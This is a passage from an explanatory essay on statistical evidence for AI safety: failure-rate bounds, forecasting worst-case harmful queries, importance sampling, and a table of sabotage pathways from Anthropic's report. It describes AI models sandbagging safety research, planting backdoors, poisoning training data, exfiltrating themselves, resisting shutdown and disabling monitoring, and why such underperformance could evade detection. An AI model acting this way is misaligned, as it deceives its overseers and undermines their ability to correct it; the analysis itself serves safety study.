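which gives n ≥ 58m, approximately. A developer that wanted this assurance for one year would need 58 clean years at the same volume, or one clean year with 58 times as much use.

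These results give the highest failure rate consistent with the record, which may be far from the most likely rate. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied the reliability of safety-critical software, considered a system that has run for some period without failing. They concluded that, if this record is the only evidence, the system has a roughly even chance of running for an equally long period again without a failure.

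The calculation starts from what someone believed about the failure rate λ before seeing the record. Someone with no information might treat all values of λ as equally likely. The chance of no failures in a time T is e^(−λT), so after a clean period the weight on each value of λ is proportional to e^(−λT), and high rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over these weights gives

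chance of a clean further period = T/(T + t).

If the further period is as long as the record (t = T), the chance is one half. If it is ten times as long, the chance is 1 in 11. The record has to be 19 times as long as the further period for the chance to reach 95%.

Like the zero-failure bound, the result assumes a constant failure rate and unchanged conditions. It also assumes that all rates are equally likely at the start, which people with more information would dispute. The table shows the chance of a second period of equal length without failures under other starting beliefs.

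| Belief before the record | Chance that the next equal period is clean |
|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 50% |
| Lower rates more likely, with weight proportional to 1/√λ | 71% |
| All rates equally likely, plus earlier evidence worth nine such clean periods | 91% |
| A 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero; otherwise any rate up to 100 failures per period equally likely | 99.5% |

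Anthropic's argument from earlier models resembles the last row, because it assumes that dangerous hidden goals are either absent or would probably have shown up many times by now. On those assumptions, a clean record raises the probability that the failure rate is zero from 50% to 99%. Most of that increase comes from the figure of 100. If a model with dangerous goals would fail at most once per period on average, the same record would raise the probability only to 61%.

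Nobody can run a system for 19 lifetimes to be confident about a single lifetime, so Littlewood and Strigini's argument is a reason to look for other evidence. A developer who claims great reliability has to rely on knowledge of how engineers built the system, or on tests that reveal more than whether it failed.

### Learning from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a test of that sort. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. A query that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time will usually pass, as will one that gets a harmful answer one time in a billion, so a pass doesn't show that the first query was a near miss.

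They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour in question. In principle, one can estimate it by giving the model the same query many times and counting. From the elicitation probabilities they calculate three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
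- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each query once. It is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries, where p is each one's elicitation probability.

Two invented deployments of 100,000 queries show why all three are useful.

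| | Every query has p = 0.003% | One query has p = 95%, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.003% | 95% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 95% | 95% |

A developer could fix the deployment on the right by finding and blocking one query. The deployment on the left has no such query, so the developer could fix it only by changing how the model behaves in general. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no individual query is very dangerous.

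### How the forecast works

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. The highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel.

1. Turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
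2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to the share 1/n to predict the highest score in a deployment of n queries, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line implies that when the worst query's probability of producing a failure is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6) and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4), the exponent has shrunk to two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%. In 100,000 it should be 1.7%, and in a million 6.5%. A developer could predict this even though no query in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a failure.

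The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with up to 100,000 automatically written queries for each. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a telling keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

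Across all the settings for worst-query risk, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, then even if every forecast in that 72% was off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 on average.

The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where forecasts from the highest scores were off by a factor of about six to seven on average. Those from the bell curve were off by a factor of at least 2,000, because a slight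 error in the tail causes a huge error in the estimate of how often something crosses a threshold.

The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its product. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of these prompts made Claude 3.5 Sonnet seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points for questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended work.

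### How far can the line extend?

In these experiments, the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But 3 billion queries, one day's use, is about 33,000 times as many as 90,000, and the forecast depends on a line through ten points.

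In the example above, the exponent shrank to two-thirds with each tenfold increase in queries, and the first query with a probability above 50% would appear after about 2.4 billion queries. If the true fraction were 0.6, it would appear after about 120 million, and if it were 0.75, after about a trillion. A developer with 3 billion queries a day would reach 120 million within an hour and a trillion after nearly a year. A test of 1,000 queries could easily fail to tell these fractions apart.

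The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test, so it forecasts the effect of more queries but not of changes in how people use the model. People who want harmful information adapt when their attempts fail, and a developer that moves from chat to agents changes the queries completely. When use is steadier, the researchers suggest applying the method to live traffic. Developers could then monitor the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning, and use the line to estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk.

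The 86% figure describes how well the forecasts worked on the study's models, which are from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations and long out of date. A newer model with rarer failures would probably need a larger test to produce enough data to fit the line, and its tail may not have the same shape.

### Measuring one-in-10,000 chances cheaply

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling is slow. If a harmful answer comes once in 10,000 responses, a developer needs tens of thousands of responses to estimate the rate at all well. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by measuring the probability of a fixed answer, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different wordings.

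Angell and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes, so that harmful answers become common. They then collect answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes this answer ÷ probability that the unsafe version does.

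The average weight, counting safe answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. In a simplified example, 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The paper's estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

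The paper's results also show that a single answer reveals little. The researchers gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. They first recorded the one answer each model produces when it always chooses the most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at the first attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
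|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models with the same failure rate on the first attempt are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 attempts. The wording of a request matters just as much. One request to Llama-3.1-8B had roughly a one-in-8-million chance of getting a harmful answer, but an innocent paraphrase of it had a 28% chance. A service that handles billions of messages will receive most requests in many wordings, so the failure rate for the safest-looking wording is a poor guide to the others.

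Angell and colleagues then split 7,725 paraphrases at random and used their estimates from 30% of them to predict the worst query in the rest. The predictions were close. This was an easier task than Jones and colleagues' because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the one used for prediction. If the split was by paraphrase, as the description suggests, nearly every "unseen" request would also have had other wordings in the set used for prediction.

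The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also depends on another model to recognise harmful answers. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering, a very different setting from an agent working for two hours.

### Do large counts mislead?

A developer could fairly object that 90,000 failures a day sounds alarming mainly because 3 billion messages is hard to picture. If each failure wastes a minute and the average message saves one, the service wastes 1,500 hours a day and saves 50 million. The harm is 0.003% of the benefit, and would be the same fraction for a service a thousand times smaller, because both grow in proportion to the number of messages.

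For harms and benefits that add up in this way, the objection is right. The relevant figures are the failure rate and the harm of a failure relative to the benefit of a success. If one failure did as much harm as 100,000 successful messages did good, a failure rate of 0.003% would make the total harm three times the total benefit, at any scale. A count that ignores severity lumps together people who receive an invented search result and people who receive dangerous advice.

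A count also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cause about 1,090 deaths in 100 billion miles. Self-driving cars with a rate 25% lower would cause about 820, which is an appalling number but still an improvement. Few comparable figures exist for AI. The right comparison for a ChatGPT answer might be asking a doctor, using a search engine or not asking at all, depending on the user. For sabotage by an AI agent, it might be sabotage by an employee.

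Even with a good human baseline, equal failure rates would not mean equal risk. A thousand employees have different habits, so they rarely make the same mistake on the same day, while a thousand copies of one model may all make it after a single update. The expected number of failures is the same, but the model would have far more of them on its worst days.

In the summary of its February report, Anthropic judges that its AI development and deployment so far pass "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it names there is that the company remains in a position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities, and it gives no figures there for the harms or the benefits. A ratio of hours lost to hours saved would be little help for catastrophic risks anyway, since no amount of saved time makes up for a catastrophe.

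### When does one failure suffice?

When harms add up, the expected number of failures is the natural measure, and halving the failure rate halves the expected harm. When a single failure is enough for disaster, the chance of at least one failure matters instead, and halving the rate may barely reduce it. If a developer lowers the expected number of failures from 20 to 10, the chance of at least one stays above 99.99%, whereas lowering the expected number from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts that chance from 18% to 9.5%.

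Anthropic's February report draws a similar distinction in its analysis of sabotage. For eight pathways to catastrophe, it roughly estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It also rates how much the model's lack of inclination to misbehave, along with monitoring and related safeguards, reduces the likelihood of each pathway.

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity | Protection from lack of inclination | Protection from monitoring |
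|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Backdoors in code for later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
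| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

A clean record is most useful against the pathways that need a high frequency. A model that has to misbehave thousands of times in unrelated situations needs a persistent goal, and Anthropic reasons that its investigations would probably have found one. The model would also have to escape notice every time. If each act has a 1% chance of detection and the acts are independent, the chance that nobody detects any of them is

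0.99^k,

where k is the number of acts. That is 90% for ten acts and 37% for a hundred, but only about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Even poor monitoring is enough to expose a model that needs a thousand acts. Anthropic adds that a handful of clearly detected attempts could lead it to withdraw or heavily modify the model, which would end the campaign early.

This reasoning is weaker for deliberately poor research, although that pathway needs the most acts. A buggy experiment or an unpromising suggestion looks like an ordinary mistake, so the chance of detection may be close to zero each time and remain low even over a thousand acts. Anthropic considers it fairly likely that a model doing this regularly would reveal itself in its written reasoning. But the model might not need to write anything down if both the reason to underperform and the way to do it are obvious. The company relies more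 on the model's lack of inclination to underperform, and to a lesser degree on people's continued involvement in the research. At the time, it thought selective underperformance was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

Billions of clean conversations offer less reassurance about the low-frequency pathways, because a record that allows up to three failures per period is weak evidence against a disaster that takes only one. For these pathways, Anthropic relies partly on how hard it would be for the model to recognise a rare, high-stakes opportunity and then exploit it without a visible slip. That protection weakens as models improve, regardless of their record.

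A developer can also arrange its work so that serious harm takes more than one failure. Anthropic says it tries not to depend too heavily on any single experiment or line of research, and it expects that most harm from targeted sabotage could be undone if caught reasonably quickly. If the expected number of successful acts of sabotage in a year is 1, the chance of at least one is 63%, but the chance of at least three is 8% and of at least five 0.4%. These figures assume that the acts are independent. If an agent starts by disabling the monitoring, every later act becomes easier, and five successful acts may be almost as likely as one.
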